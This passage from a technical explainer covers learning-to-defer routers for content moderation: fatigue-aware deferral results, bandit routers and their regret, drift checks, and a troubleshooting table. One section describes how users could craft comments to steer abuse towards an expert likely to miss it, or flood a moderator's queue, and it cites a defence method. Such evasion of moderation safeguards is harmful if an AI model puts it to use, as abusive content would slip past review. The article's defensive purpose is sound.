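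Mou and colleagues tested their system on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired during each working day. They measured AUROC, the probability that a system ranks a random case with the condition above a random case without it. AUROC was 0.792 with an ordinary deferral system and 0.836 with theirs. With a fatigue pattern from emergency radiology, it rose from 0.774 to 0.806. They took the patterns from a study of real radiologists but exaggerated the decline to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gains in a hospital would probably be smaller. On abusive tweets, with a simulated moderator whose accuracy fell steadily, the system's accuracy rose from 90.7% to 92.1%.

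Feedback on an annotator's recent answers helped when their accuracy departed unexpectedly from the usual daily pattern. It added as much as 0.58 points when accuracy temporarily dropped 15 points below the learned curve. Vendor updates follow no daily pattern, so the site still needs its own checks for them.

Mou and colleagues also point out that a system that rarely defers can't detect when an expert recovers. If the website stops sending technical comments to the large model, its operators won't find out that the vendor has fixed the problem unless they keep testing the model.

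### Routers that keep learning

The site could instead let the router update itself after every comment. Such a router usually has *bandit feedback*, meaning it learns only how its chosen expert did, so it sometimes has to try others. Theorists measure what the router loses while learning as *regret*, its total cost minus that of a benchmark policy on the same inputs. If regret grows more slowly than the number of inputs, the average extra cost per input shrinks towards zero.

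To keep learning, the method of Dang and colleagues picks an option at random with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, capped at one half, which gives 10% at the thousandth input and 1% at the millionth. Its regret over T inputs grows at most as fast as T^(2/3). This bound improves to √T only if one option is good and all the others are almost certain to fail. On the website, several experts are right on most comments, so only the T^(2/3) bound could apply.

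The benchmark for regret matters as much as the rate. Dang and colleagues compare their router with the best fixed rule in hindsight. Suppose the large model is right on 95% of technical comments in the first half of the year and 65% in the second. Its average cost on them over the year is 0.22, so the best fixed rule sends it every technical comment all year. A router that never adjusted to the change would have no regret against that rule, but its average cost on technical comments in the second half would be 0.07 higher than necessary.

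Montreuil and colleagues use a stricter benchmark, which picks the best expert and correction at each step from what is known beforehand. Their method's regret grows roughly as √T · log T, but the proof assumes the expected errors follow a fixed formula based on recorded information. Both guarantees cover changes in an expert only if the recorded information reflects them, so the site should record the model's version number and recent error rate.

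Discarding old data in response to drift can make a router perform worse. In Montreuil and colleagues' comparison, two methods that restart learning when they detect a change both had higher costs than a simpler method without restarts on all four data sets. In two of the data sets the experts were fixed models, so the restarts may have discarded records that were still useful.

### Inputs written to mislead the router

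Someone may also alter an input on purpose. A user could add technical terms to an abusive comment so that it goes to an expert more likely to miss the abuse, or post many ambiguous comments to fill the moderator's queue. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) shows that altered inputs can greatly worsen the performance of existing two-stage routers. It also proposes a training method, SARD, which has consistency guarantees and still performed well under the same attacks.

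### Symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The router passed its audit but misses its target from the first day | It passed by luck or with too little margin | Audit it again on new comments and require a margin |
| The experts' shares change, but their accuracy on each kind of comment doesn't | Input shift | Read a sample of recent comments and look for kinds that were absent from training |
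| The shares stay the same, but one expert makes more mistakes | Expert drift | Repeat a fixed set of labelled comments |
| Nearly every comment goes to one expert | Collapse, or that expert really is the best | Compare the expected costs for each kind of comment |
| Fees rise, but the shares don't change | Longer answers or new prices | Compare token counts and bills with the cost matrix |
| An expert gets no work long after a bad period | The router no longer sees that expert's results | Send the expert a few random comments each day |
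| The moderator's queue suddenly fills with similar comments | A new topic, or users trying to mislead the router | Read the comments and see who posted them |
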